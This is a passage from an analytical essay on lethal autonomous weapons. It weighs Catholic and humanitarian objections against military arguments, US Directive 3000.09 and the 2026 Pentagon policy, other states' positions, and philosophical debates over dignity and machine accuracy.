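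The Holy See and secular humanitarians differ more in their reasons than in their demands. Since its first statements in Geneva, the Holy See has asked whether anyone may delegate killing to a machine, even if the weapon is lawful. In *Archbishop Tomasi*, Tomasi (2014) told experts that autonomous weapons had a "huge deficit" that respect for humanitarian law alone could not address. The Catholic Herald quotes him asking whether machines programmed to comply with the law could truly replace humans in decisions over life and death. He said they could not, because such decisions require compassion and insight, which nobody can program.

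Whether someone may launch an attack without choosing who will die is a separate question from whether a weapon can comply with humanitarian law, and it comes first. Vatican diplomats have not always kept the two apart. The Holy See Mission's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* said that autonomous weapons can never be "morally responsible subjects" capable of complying with humanitarian law. If that were the whole objection, the first question would never come up, because no such weapon could pass the legal test. The ICRC avoids the confusion. It holds that people, not machines, comply with the law and that a human always makes the decision to attack, so the first question still arises.

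Human Rights Watch also holds that legal compliance does not settle the question, arguing that the violation of dignity would remain even if engineers solved the problem of assessing targets. In its 2021 position, the ICRC listed the replacement of human decisions about life and death by "sensor, software and machine processes" as an ethical concern, separate from its legal ones. Guterres and Spoljaric imply the same view when they speak of a moral red line.

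However, these bodies apply it only to weapons that target people. The Catholic argument from moral judgement is broader because it also covers the sailors aboard a warship that a munition selects by radar signature.

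## The military case for autonomy in weapons

The crew of that warship may owe their lives to an autonomous weapon of their own. Much of the military case for autonomy extends the reasoning behind ships' missile defences to other weapons. The officers and officials who make this case, few of whom want machines to run wars, think that a commander who knows a weapon's limits and confines it to the right place already controls it, and that requiring approval for every shot would sometimes lead to deaths.

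### Speed and numbers

Suppose a ship's radar picks up a missile skimming the waves 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second it arrives in about 80 seconds, and at three times that speed in under 30. In that time the crew must recognise it as hostile, assign a weapon to it and fire, perhaps more than once. If ten missiles arrive together, nobody has time to approve each shot. The captain has to authorise the firing beforehand by switching the guns to automatic, and after that can only stop the guns.

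Autonomy could also let an army attack with more drones than it has pilots. A remotely piloted drone occupies a pilot for as long as it flies, so an army with a thousand pilots can fly about a thousand drones at once. Anduril, an American arms company, advertises software that lets one operator direct a team of cheap drones. Pentagon officials also hope such drones will be much cheaper to build than the tanks and ships they destroy.

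In its new targeting doctrine of April 2026, the US Joint Staff applied the argument from speed to attacks in general. The doctrine is not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it for an article that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Joint Staff wrote that faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". People now start actions, but the Joint Staff expects AI to start them while people monitor. It acknowledged that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

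The need for speed is a much stronger reason for autonomy in defence than in attack, because attackers can usually choose when to strike, while a ship's crew must respond whenever a missile arrives. Even if a rocket launcher will drive away in five minutes, somebody has time to check an image of it before the strike. Armed forces also create some of this time pressure themselves, because each side's faster weapons leave the other less time to think.

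### Jamming

A drone's pilot depends on a radio link to receive the camera's picture and send commands. An enemy can jam the signal, and hills or buildings can block it as the drone descends. Without software to take over, a drone that loses the link is likely to miss its target or crash.

Engineers can deal with a lost or jammed link without letting the weapon choose its own target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes several weapons that operate on their own only after a person has chosen a target or group of targets. The Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, can keep chasing a selected target after the link fails. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukrainian operators attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. The operators chose groups of targets on their screens, but after losing contact the drones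 could steer, pick out targets within the group and detonate on impact. Both armies in Ukraine also control some drones through a thin optical cable that unspools behind them. Radio jamming cannot affect the cable, but its length limits the drones' range.

Russia's V2U seems to go further, as it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition when Russia deployed it in February 2025.

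Jamming therefore justifies only limited autonomy when the pilot can find the target before the link fails, because software then just has to finish an attack that a person chose. A weapon needs to select targets itself only when it is searching behind the enemy's jammers for something nobody has located. Nobody can call off the strike there either, so in this case the military need conflicts most directly with the Holy See's demand that humans keep control even when communications are lost.

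### The lives of soldiers and civilians

Some military ethicists regard protecting soldiers as a duty. In *Moral Predators* (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that it is wrong to order someone to take a potentially lethal risk that the mission does not require. On his view, a commander ought to send an unmanned aircraft if it can carry out a justified attack as well as a crewed one. Strawser was defending remotely piloted aircraft, however, and in 2015 he co-wrote a paper against autonomous weapons.

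Autonomy can protect soldiers even where drones have already replaced pilots. Drone crews often work close to the front, and their transmissions can reveal where they are. A crew whose munition needs no link can launch it and leave. Hegseth expects that troops will probably have to fight directly less often because of autonomous systems, according to APN's *Глава Пентагона заявил, что военные действия грядущего будут опираться "на ИИ"*, a Russian report. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes US Army plans that include unmanned supply boats and machines that breach obstacles. Such systems take soldiers out of very dangerous jobs without choosing anyone to kill, so neither the Pope nor the Red Cross has a reason to object to them.

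Leo XIV responds directly to this argument with his worry that war becomes easier when one side risks fewer of its own people. In Geneva in 2014, India's delegate similarly warned against weapons that might encourage states to settle disputes by force because they expected fewer casualties. A commander can accept this as a warning to governments and still refuse to expose a platoon to fire to make war less tempting.

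The argument from precision is that autonomy in weapons can reduce harm to civilians. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, President Donald Trump promises "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". The United States had described ways to reduce such harm in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva experts. Munitions could disable themselves if they found no target, and software could warn commanders about civilians in an area. Robots could also reduce the need to shoot in self-defence. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching car carries a bomb may fire to stay alive, but a robot can wait because losing it would cost only money. Some people also claim that machines could behave better than soldiers, which is a separate ethical dispute.

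This case is plausible but limited, because hitting a target precisely is different from choosing the right one. If a munition misidentifies a farmer's lorry as a launcher, landing within a metre of its aim point will kill the farmer. A smaller warhead and a tighter search area reduce the risk from such a mistake, whether or not a person chose the lorry.

### The fear of falling behind

Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 makes the argument from rivalry most plainly. Writing for the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department, he presented AI as a matter of American military dominance. He called AI adoption "a race", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, and said the United States must build on its lead over its adversaries. He also told the department to accept that moving too slowly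 was a greater risk than AI that did not behave quite as intended.

Two rival militaries might both be safer if neither had weapons that selected their own targets. But if only one abstains, it may lose its drones to jamming and its ships to massed attacks, so each has a reason to build the weapons whatever the other does. A promise to abstain would also be hard to check, because the difference between a weapon that selects its own targets and one that waits for an operator may be a setting. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out an entire attack by themselves, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision. An inspector who examined one on the ground could not tell whether its owner would leave that decision to an operator in a war.

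This argument probably influences governments most, but it does not show that using the weapons is right. It is a reason not to disarm alone, and equally a reason to want an agreement that binds rivals. Governments could also use it to defend almost any weapon, including blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has had written rules on autonomous weapons longer than most countries. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the update lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a new working group to guide officials through reviews. Experts told the publication that the changes made the procedure clearer but imposed no major new limits.

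The central rule of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department leaves "appropriate" undefined. American diplomats explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings.

The rest of the directive is more specific. Suppose an American company proposed the loitering munition that searches for launcher lorries in a zone ten kilometres across:

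- Before formal development, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would have to approve it: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops received it, the vice chairman and the policy chief would have to approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.
- Testers would have to try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, for example by setting out decoys.
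- The munition would have to keep to the area and period that the commander intended. If it could not, it would have to break off or ask an operator for further instructions.
- Operators would need controls they could readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- If engineers later gave it substantially different software or a new kind of target, the senior review would start again.

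The commander who launched it would also have to use appropriate care and obey the law of war, but nobody would have to approve the particular lorry. The directive does not forbid weapons that select people, and it does not require an operator to be in constant control.

Many weapons are exempt from the senior review. These include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, and supervised systems that protect bases, ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, provided they shoot at equipment and not at people. The Pentagon apparently considers it more serious to let a machine select people, but it responds by requiring more senior approval.

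The categories can be hard to tell apart. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to hit its members. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The drones would then have to decide which tanks in the area had belonged to the formation the brigade chose. The Pentagon has not explained whether drones may make that decision.

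The directive does not cover mines, cyberweapons or software that is not itself a weapon, so the software that gives an officer a list of suspected launchers may never go through this review. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the Pentagon treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system in the directive's next version. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to other gaps, including waivers from the reviews and the exclusion of the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

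According to Just Security, the natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous weapons for attack, though the Pentagon has never said so directly. The directive's wording sets conditions for such weapons but does not ban them.

### Acceleration in 2026

The January memorandum left the directive in place but changed the priorities of the people who apply it. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) lists removing bureaucratic obstacles among the memorandum's broad aims. In a passage quoted by AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, Hegseth wanted officials to redesign procedures and tactics as if today's AI had existed when their predecessors created them. Officials with that instruction might see a months-long review as an obstacle, even if a weapons tester sees it as a safeguard.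 Hegseth took a similar position with suppliers, telling the AI company Anthropic that it had to allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

On 5 June Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. He wanted AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and to respect the chain of command. No new version seems to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline, so the January 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

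On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and intend to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. Congress may have to legislate to give it the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants.

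The military case depends heavily on testing and oversight. Hegseth is asking for both to move faster, and there is reason to doubt that they will keep up. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and four said their project's requirements did not match the department's own principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after troops received it. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

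### Other governments

Russia holds that existing law is enough. In a 2019 working paper for the Geneva experts, it argued that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators, and it has opposed both a new treaty and a moratorium. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, which covered the 2021 review conference, explained that Russia does not like to restrict itself in advance. Russia has also proposed a definition of these weapons that excludes munitions, so it might leave out loitering munitions such as the V2U, which are the weapons that worry other governments most.

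China has called for a ban on a very narrow class of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper, it listed five features of an "unacceptable" weapon: it is lethal, no human controls it at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it teaches itself to do things its makers did not expect. Most analysts understand China to mean only weapons with all five. On this reading the Harpy would be acceptable, because it has an abort condition and attacks only radars. Few armies would want a weapon that met the whole description, and the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China would therefore give up almost nothing under such a ban, and proposing it lets China appear more willing to compromise than the United States.

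Israel, whose industry makes the Harpy, has long argued in Geneva that the right amount of human judgement depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that autonomy may help attackers obey the law. Israel, the United States and Russia opposed binding rules in November 2026, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). India considers a treaty premature and wants the talks to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto. In December 2023, India was one of four states to vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, although it had expressed some of the critics' concerns nine years earlier.

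In its 2022 policy on defence AI, the United Kingdom ruled out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Despite its wording, this standard is not necessarily stricter than the American one, because a British commander could argue that tight limits on time and area were enough human involvement.

Ukraine has the most immediate reasons to want autonomous weapons, because it faces a larger army and constant jamming. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister for digital affairs, told the Associated Press in early 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were a logical and inevitable next step. Two years later, Ukrainian operators still chose the target groups in Operation Spiderweb, which suggests that a country fighting for survival may keep people involved in decisions to kill when it can.

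NATO has no common position on a treaty because its members disagree. In the alliance's 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, they agreed that military AI should be lawful, traceable, reliable and open to human intervention, and that people must remain accountable. These principles do not settle whether a person has to approve each target.

### Voluntary rules

Some governments that reject a treaty still support rules. In 2021 the American delegation said a non-binding text could clarify what the law requires and encourage responsible behaviour. The United States issued such a text in February 2023, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, and 58 states had endorsed it by late 2024. These states undertake to review new weapons for legality, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, test systems, train people not to trust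 them too much, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration bans no weapons and sets no penalty for states that break these commitments.

At about the same time, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the result, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

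Diplomats can agree on voluntary texts quickly, and these texts can cover decision-support software as well as weapons. Armies can also copy each other's test procedures without waiting for Russia to agree. But if a government thinks its enemies will gain an advantage by ignoring a limit, a promise with no inspection or penalty gives it little reason to keep the limit itself.

### Officers who want firmer control

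Some senior officers have described the issue in terms similar to those religious leaders use. In 2017 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking US military officer, told senators that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, is less absolute. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), he can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but he thinks people must first have confidence that "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

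Bradley is concerned about reliability, which matters to soldiers because their own safety depends on it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped draft the original directive, compared human and software errors. A tired operator may attack the wrong vehicle once, and the next operator may notice the error. If a thousand munitions share a fault, they can all make the same mistake before anyone understands what is happening, and they may attack friendly troops.

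The need to preserve military command is another reason to limit autonomy. France's defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, concluded in 2021 that the country should not use fully autonomous lethal weapons. One of its objections was that such weapons would break the chain of command, since a machine could set or change its own mission without an order. The committee still accepted weapons with some autonomous functions, if commanders defined the task and the limits. Officers can share the concern about command without relying on arguments about conscience. Armies spend years training soldiers not to open fire on their own initiative, and generals are reluctant to own weapons that might do so.

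US Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the bill would also create a robotics command much like the one Hegseth wants. Its members evidently think the military can buy far more autonomous weapons and still keep people in charge of killing. After the November conference in Geneva, some former military officials argued that states should be ready to seek an agreement outside the consensus talks, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

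### Where the Church and the armed forces agree

Both the Pentagon and the Holy See hold that people remain responsible for what a weapon does and that humanitarian law applies to its use. States in the CCW, including Russia, have accepted both points as common principles since 2019. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also calls for data and methods that investigators can audit, controls that operators understand, and a means of switching off systems that behave in unintended ways. One design could satisfy many of these requirements and many of those in the Holy See's November paper.

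The Pentagon and the Church disagree about whether a machine may select a human target. The Pentagon would allow it if the weapon passed its tests, senior officials approved it and the commander obeyed the law, but the Church would not allow it even then. Military lawyers can reply that the commander decided to kill when launching the weapon, and that the munition only carried out the decision, as a shell does. This reply becomes weaker as the search area grows, the search lasts longer and the target profile becomes broader, until the commander has decided little more than that somebody may be killed. Some officers would refuse to launch at that point for reasons of their own, but the American rules leave them to judge where that point is.

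## Would a machine that made fewer mistakes still be wrong to use?

The disagreement between the Pentagon and the Church over weapons that select human targets would matter most if such a weapon killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Supporters of the weapon could then argue that keeping humans in charge leads to more civilian deaths, and opponents would need a reason strong enough to justify those deaths.

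### Arkin's case for the machine

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines may eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. His main reason, which the United States also gave in Geneva, is that a robot need not shoot in self-defence. If a man at a checkpoint reaches for what may be a gun or a telephone, a robot could hold its fire until the object was identified.

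Machines also feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge, which motivate many war crimes. They can combine data from more sensors than a person can follow. Arkin thinks they could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He cites the American cruiser Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew thought a fighter was diving at them, although the ship's system showed the aircraft climbing.

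Schieman, discussing Arkin's 2009 book, notes that Arkin asks only that machines do better than soldiers, not that they be perfect. If machines did better, Arkin thinks armies might have a duty to use them. He points out that Human Rights Watch has made a similar moral case for using precision-guided bombs in cities.

There is good evidence that soldiers sometimes mistreat civilians and make poor decisions. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army mental health survey in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines in Iraq agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) cites decades of psychological research on how bias, emotion and exhaustion distort people's decisions, particularly when they are in danger.

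There is hardly any evidence that machines do better than people. Arkin tested a prototype in simulation, which he called "baby-steps", and expected success "not soon and not easily". He supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they met international standards. Software has since become much better at recognising objects, but no armed force seems to have published a comparison of civilian deaths when autonomous weapons and people attack similar targets. *Programmed to Obey* (2025), a law article, still treats whether machines can outperform humans as open to debate.

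Arkin's comparison with a frightened infantryman also overstates the machine's advantage. An army that can afford autonomous munitions can usually fly piloted drones as well, and a drone's operator, who is in no danger from the man at the checkpoint, can wait as patiently as a robot. Most of the benefit of not having to shoot first therefore comes from moving the person out of danger, which does not require autonomy. An autonomous weapon could still act faster and without anger.

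A machine would not kill in anger, but it would also carry out an order to commit a massacre unless it had a rule against doing so. Some soldiers refuse such orders, and a government planning a massacre needs its soldiers to obey, whether or not they are angry. *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), by the political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic, recalls the philosopher Günther Anders's fear that people could become "like screws in a machine", contributing to acts whose effects they never see.

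### Could anyone prove that the machine was better?

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, would allow an autonomous weapon only in situations where it obeys humanitarian law at least as well as soldiers would, and he puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. He expects machines to pass this test in the air and at sea well before they pass it in crowded cities, where they may never do so. Arkin is bolder in one respect, since the missions he later suggested for such weapons include clearing rooms, where families may be present.

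Heller also thinks the law suits machines better than critics admit, because much of it depends on visible signs. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting, and he surrenders through a visible act such as raising his hands or waving a white flag. Recognising these signs means classifying objects, which people often do poorly. Heller accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

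Heller's critics doubt that a state could prove its machine makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Marta Bo, another international lawyer, points out that there are few statistics on human targeting errors to compare with a machine's, and that accuracy on one set of data may not carry over to a new battlefield. Schwarz and Renic (2025) say in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that engineers often build and test these systems on small, artificial or unsuitable samples. Heller replies that soldiers also meet situations they weren't trained for, and that no exercise can make them fear death as a battle does.

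That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes soldiers are reliable, but it does not supply the figures that Heller's own test requires. He cites statistics on how often soldiers hit what they aim at, which matters to bystanders, but not on how often they aim at the wrong person. For now, a state could probably pass the test with a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea, but not with a munition that searches a town for fighters.

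### Why killing by machine might be wrong anyway

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, put the objection in principle to governments in 2013 as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) accepted many of the advantages that Arkin describes. Robots do not panic, seek revenge or rape, and in some situations they might tell civilians from fighters better than soldiers can. He then asked whether letting them decide whom to kill would still be wrong even if they were proven to save lives on average. If so, he wrote, no degree of technical competence could justify using them.

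Heyns thought using such a machine would still be wrong because a person should have to decide on each killing and live with having done so. Handing the decision to a machine removes a person's chance to deliberate and hold back. He observed that people let machines judge whether a tennis ball is out but not whether a defendant is guilty. He also worried about measuring robots against the legal minimum. Soldiers sometimes do worse than the law requires, but they can also do better, while a robot built to meet the minimum cannot show mercy.

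George Orwell described such a moment from the Spanish Civil War. He had an enemy soldier in his sights, but the man was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands, and Orwell did not shoot. The man was a lawful target, so a machine that followed the law perfectly could lawfully have killed him.

In a later article, Heyns (2017) argued that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy even if the weapons were clearly better than humans at targeting and could save many lives. He reaches the same conclusion as the Catholic argument about moral judgement, but bases it on human rights.

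The philosopher Peter Asaro makes the objection a legal one. He thinks humanitarian law implicitly requires a human to decide to use lethal force, so any killing a machine decides on is arbitrary and violates the right to life. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a blog post on the dignity debate, quotes his conclusion that "we must prohibit the use of such systems". Asaro must be using "arbitrary" to mean that nobody has weighed the reasons for this particular death, since in the everyday sense a machine that applies one rule consistently is less arbitrary than a tired soldier.

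Bradley Strawser, the philosopher who had earlier defended piloted drones, joins Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins in objecting that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. In one of their examples, a soldier who hates an ethnic group enlists to kill its members, but follows every order and shoots only lawful targets. Most people would still not want him in the army, because he kills for a terrible reason. In another, a soldier kills only lawful targets but cannot see why taking a life is serious. They argue that an autonomous weapon resembles the second soldier because it cannot treat anything as a reason, so something is wrong with using it even if its choices match those of a good soldier.

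These three philosophers treat the objection as a strong reason against using such a machine, but one that other reasons can outweigh, for instance if the machine made far fewer mistakes. Heyns, by contrast, treats the objection as decisive. Even so, a short reply, *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, disputes that it succeeds as an argument in principle.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the weapon is enough of an agent to choose whom to kill. If it is, the comparison with soldiers makes sense. But if the weapon is only a tool, the commander is acting through it and can have good reasons for launching it. Robert Sparrow's *Robots and respect* faces a similar difficulty. He thinks the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics admit, but argues that the principle of distinction rests on respect for the enemy's humanity,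 which killing by robot fails to show. His argument is strongest if the robot, rather than the person who sent it, does the killing.

### How the objections to dignity fare

Dignity is hard to argue from because people mean different things by it. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, calls it an "essentially open concept" that lets fierce opponents "speak with one voice". This helps diplomats, but a philosopher has to say what the violation consists of. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* says opponents need a feature that all autonomous weapons share, that no other weapon has, and that always violates dignity, but they have not agreed on one.

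Older weapons complicate the objection that a machine does not recognise its victim as a person, because missiles and mines do not either. Heller mentions the CAPTOR, an American naval mine that released a torpedo when it detected a submarine. He also mentions "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into a place to find out whether an enemy is there, without knowing whom they may hit.

Schwarz and Renic reply that the weapons they worry about search with much broader criteria than the CAPTOR did, and that a soldier who fires blindly into a wood still understands what it means to kill and can take responsibility for it. The first reply is good, but the second is weaker because the commander who launches a loitering munition also understands killing. That leaves a difference of degree between firing a torpedo at a known submarine and sending a munition to search for hours for anyone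 who looks like a fighter.

Opponents could also accept that their objection condemns some older weapons, instead of looking for a feature that only autonomous weapons have. Most states have already banned anti-personnel mines, and Heyns mentions the lack of a human decision as one reason for the ban. But to be consistent, opponents would then have to object to some artillery fire and naval mines, which few governments would give up.

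Critics of the dignity argument, including Birnbacher, also doubt that it matters to victims whether a human or a machine chose them. Heller asks whether the nature of the fatal error matters "to a dead civilian". *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* adds that imprecise weapons have left many people to die slowly without medical care, so a weapon that killed instantly might respect dignity better.

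Yet people can be wronged without knowing it. If a court decided guilt by drawing lots and happened to convict a guilty man, he would serve the same sentence as after a fair trial, but the court would still have wronged him because nobody considered his case. Heyns can say the same of someone a machine selects as a target, which answers the objection that the victim cannot feel the difference. It does not show that the wrong is serious enough to outweigh a life saved, and a civilian who could choose beforehand would probably prefer the weapon less likely to hit their house.

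Heller's other objection is that real soldiers rarely deliberate in the way the argument requires. They fire at movement, follow drills and return fire before they have time to think. Heyns partly anticipated this, since he wanted to preserve deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". His argument therefore has little force against automating a ship's guns, where nobody would have time to deliberate anyway, but some force against automating a planned strike on a house.

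Mercy is harder to assess. Heller thinks that sparing lawful targets may do more to dehumanise war than to humanise it, especially because compassion is biased. A soldier may spare an enemy who looks like his brother and shoot one who does not, and the spared man may kill someone the next day. Nobody knows how often soldiers show mercy, because armies do not record the times their soldiers could lawfully have fired but chose not to. Orwell's story shows that a machine would remove something valuable, but not how many more people would die as a result.

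Of the three objections, the comparison with older weapons weakens the dignity argument most. It defeats the claim that every autonomous weapon violates dignity by its nature, but not the narrower claim that it is wrong to send a weapon to select people whom nobody has considered. This narrower claim also explains why better software does not answer the dignity argument. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* warns campaigners that relying on machines' inability to recognise civilians implies that killing soldiers by machine is acceptable and leaves their case open to a "technological fix".

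### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that human-controlled strikes kill 5 civilians per 100 strikes and strikes by autonomous weapons kill 2. An army carries out 100 strikes a year with people in control. With autonomous weapons, it might keep to that number, or it might increase it to 400 because the machines are cheap and put none of its soldiers at risk.

| Who selects the targets | Strikes | Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | Civilian deaths |
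|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Machines | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Machines, used more often | 400 | 2 | 8 |

At 100 strikes the machines kill two civilians, compared with five under human control. At 400 strikes, with the same accuracy, they kill eight. The machines and human control cause equal deaths if the machines carry out 250 strikes. In general, the more accurate weapon causes fewer deaths only if the number of strikes rises by a smaller factor than the error rate falls, which here is two and a half.

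Someone who objects to autonomy only because it makes force too easy to use would not object to the second row. A law that limited the army to 100 strikes would satisfy this person, and so might the ICRC's proposed limits on area, duration and number of strikes. Heyns would object to the second row as well, because machines would have selected everyone who died, including the enemy soldiers, whom the table does not count.

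An absolute ban is hardest to defend in this row, where Heyns has to accept the deaths of three civilians who might have lived. Defenders of his view can point out that some acts are wrong even when they would save lives. A surgeon, for example, may not kill one patient to give organs to five others. But that patient was not already in danger, whereas the army will carry out these strikes anyway and the machine makes them safer for bystanders. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could accept the machine here, because they allow its greater accuracy to outweigh their objection.

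The third row does not necessarily count against the machine either, because whether more strikes mean more deaths depends on what the army would otherwise have done. If the 300 extra strikes replaced shelling that would have killed ten civilians, 15 civilians would have died without the machines and eight with them.

### Does autonomy make force more frequent?

Leo XIV and many campaigners expect autonomous weapons to make wars easier to start, and Heyns explained how this might happen. He argued that people hesitate to use force because they fear dying, losing relatives and having to kill, and that autonomous weapons weaken all three fears for the side that has the weapons. Voters may then stop paying attention, and leaders may come to treat force as a question of money and diplomacy. Total deaths could rise even if each conflict killed fewer people, though Heyns offered no data for this.

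He considered the objection that his reasoning would also condemn piloted drones and high-altitude airstrikes with precision-guided bombs, which lower casualties for the side that uses them. He replied that reducing a soldier's risk differs from removing it, because a side in no danger is barely taking part in a war and is simply killing.

Armies have made too little use of weapons that select human targets for anyone to measure how these weapons affect decisions to fight. The nearest evidence concerns remotely piloted drones, which also keep the attacker's own people safe. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 563 American strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen during Barack Obama's two terms, mostly by drones, compared with 57 under George W. Bush. The rise is consistent with drones lowering the threshold for using force, but it doesn't prove that they caused it, because the administration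 also changed its policy on terrorism and nobody can observe what it would have done without drones. In Pakistan, the Bureau's annual count fell from 128 strikes in 2010 to three in 2016, although the United States still had its drones, so political decisions can raise the threshold again.

The 2011 war in Libya gives more direct evidence of how a government reasoned. American law requires a president to end "hostilities" within 60 days, or 90 at most, unless Congress approves them. Obama's administration continued its operations past the deadline without approval. It argued that they did not count as hostilities, partly because there were no American ground troops and little risk of American casualties. So the low risk to Americans helped the government avoid a legal check on force. But the operations used crewed aircraft as well as drones, so this was an effect of air power in general.

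Opinion polls support the same conclusion. In February 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 63 per cent of Americans approved of the military campaign against Islamic State, then fought mostly from the air, while 47 per cent favoured sending ground troops. The 16-point gap cannot be attributed to casualties alone, because a ground war also costs more and is harder to end.

Experiments deal with this problem by changing one feature of an imaginary mission at a time. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, 2018) used this method with American survey respondents and found more support for missions that used drones than for missions that used ground troops, although the effect depended on the mission's purpose. However, respondents' approval of an imaginary strike does not show that a president would order a real one, and governments often act without asking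 the public.

Some evidence suggests that uncrewed weapons can also calm a crisis. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had teams of security professionals play through a crisis in which an enemy shot down either a crewed aircraft or a drone. Teams that lost a drone retaliated less. A government may therefore send drones more readily but respond less violently when it loses them. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, Wood (2022) argues, without measurements, that autonomous weapons could replace some wars with smaller uses of force and deter others from starting wars.

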